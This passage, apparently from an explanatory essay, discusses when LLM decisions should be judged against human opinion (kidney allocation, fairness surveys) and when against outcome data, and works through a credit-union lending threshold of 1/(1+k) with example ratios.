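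Matching the majority's choice isn't enough when people disagree. About 17% of people's answers favored the less popular patient, compared with at most about 6% for any listed model. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it far more often than the LLMs did. After training on 3,960 human decisions, Qwen 3 14B correctly predicted 77% of people's choices, up from 58% and about as many as a simple decision tree. But more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

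Disagreement among people also limits how high an agreement score can go. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that LLMs matched individual people's judgements of whether a division of goods was fair in 55% to 67% of cases. If three out of four people accept a division, a model that always accepts it will match 75% of them, and no model can do better. Testers should compare a model's score with that maximum, not with 100%.

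Using opinion as the standard also means deciding whose opinion counts. Participants in the kidney studies came mostly from Western, educated and fairly wealthy populations. A majority may also be prejudiced, and may want something the law forbids. Pokharel and colleagues point out that official housing scores, despite their faults, came out of a social and political process. A survey of whoever is available online doesn't have the authority of that process.

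### Why a lending rule needs both

In the housing experiment with lay people, participants saw the same risk forecasts, but some favoured households at higher risk and others favoured households at lower risk. Better forecasts would have helped both groups act on their principles, but would not have shown which principle to adopt.

A lender faces the same division of labour. Zhang and Coston, citing earlier research on data scientists, note that choosing what to predict involves judgement and negotiation. The lender also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a credit union asks its members how many good borrowers it should be willing to turn away to prevent one default. If the answer is k, it should refuse an applicant when the chance of default is above

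1/(1 + k).

The bank in the earlier example lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a good loan, so its k was 10 and its threshold was 9.1%. If the credit union's members care more about access to credit and so choose a k of 4, their threshold is 20%. Repayment records can show how much money each error costs, but not how much weight the members should give to turning away a good borrower.

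The credit union then needs to know which applicants have more than a 20% chance of default. That is a forecast, so it should check the answer against repayment records, not its members' opinions. Calibration matters here too, because using a model that understates the risk would in effect replace the members' ratio with one that perhaps none of them wanted.

Outcomes can also show how much a disagreement about values matters. If some members choose a ratio of 4 and others choose 10, they will disagree only about applicants whose chance of default is between 9.1% and 20%. A well-calibrated model can estimate how many applicants that is. If there are very few, the credit union would do better to improve the forecasts than to debate the ratio.
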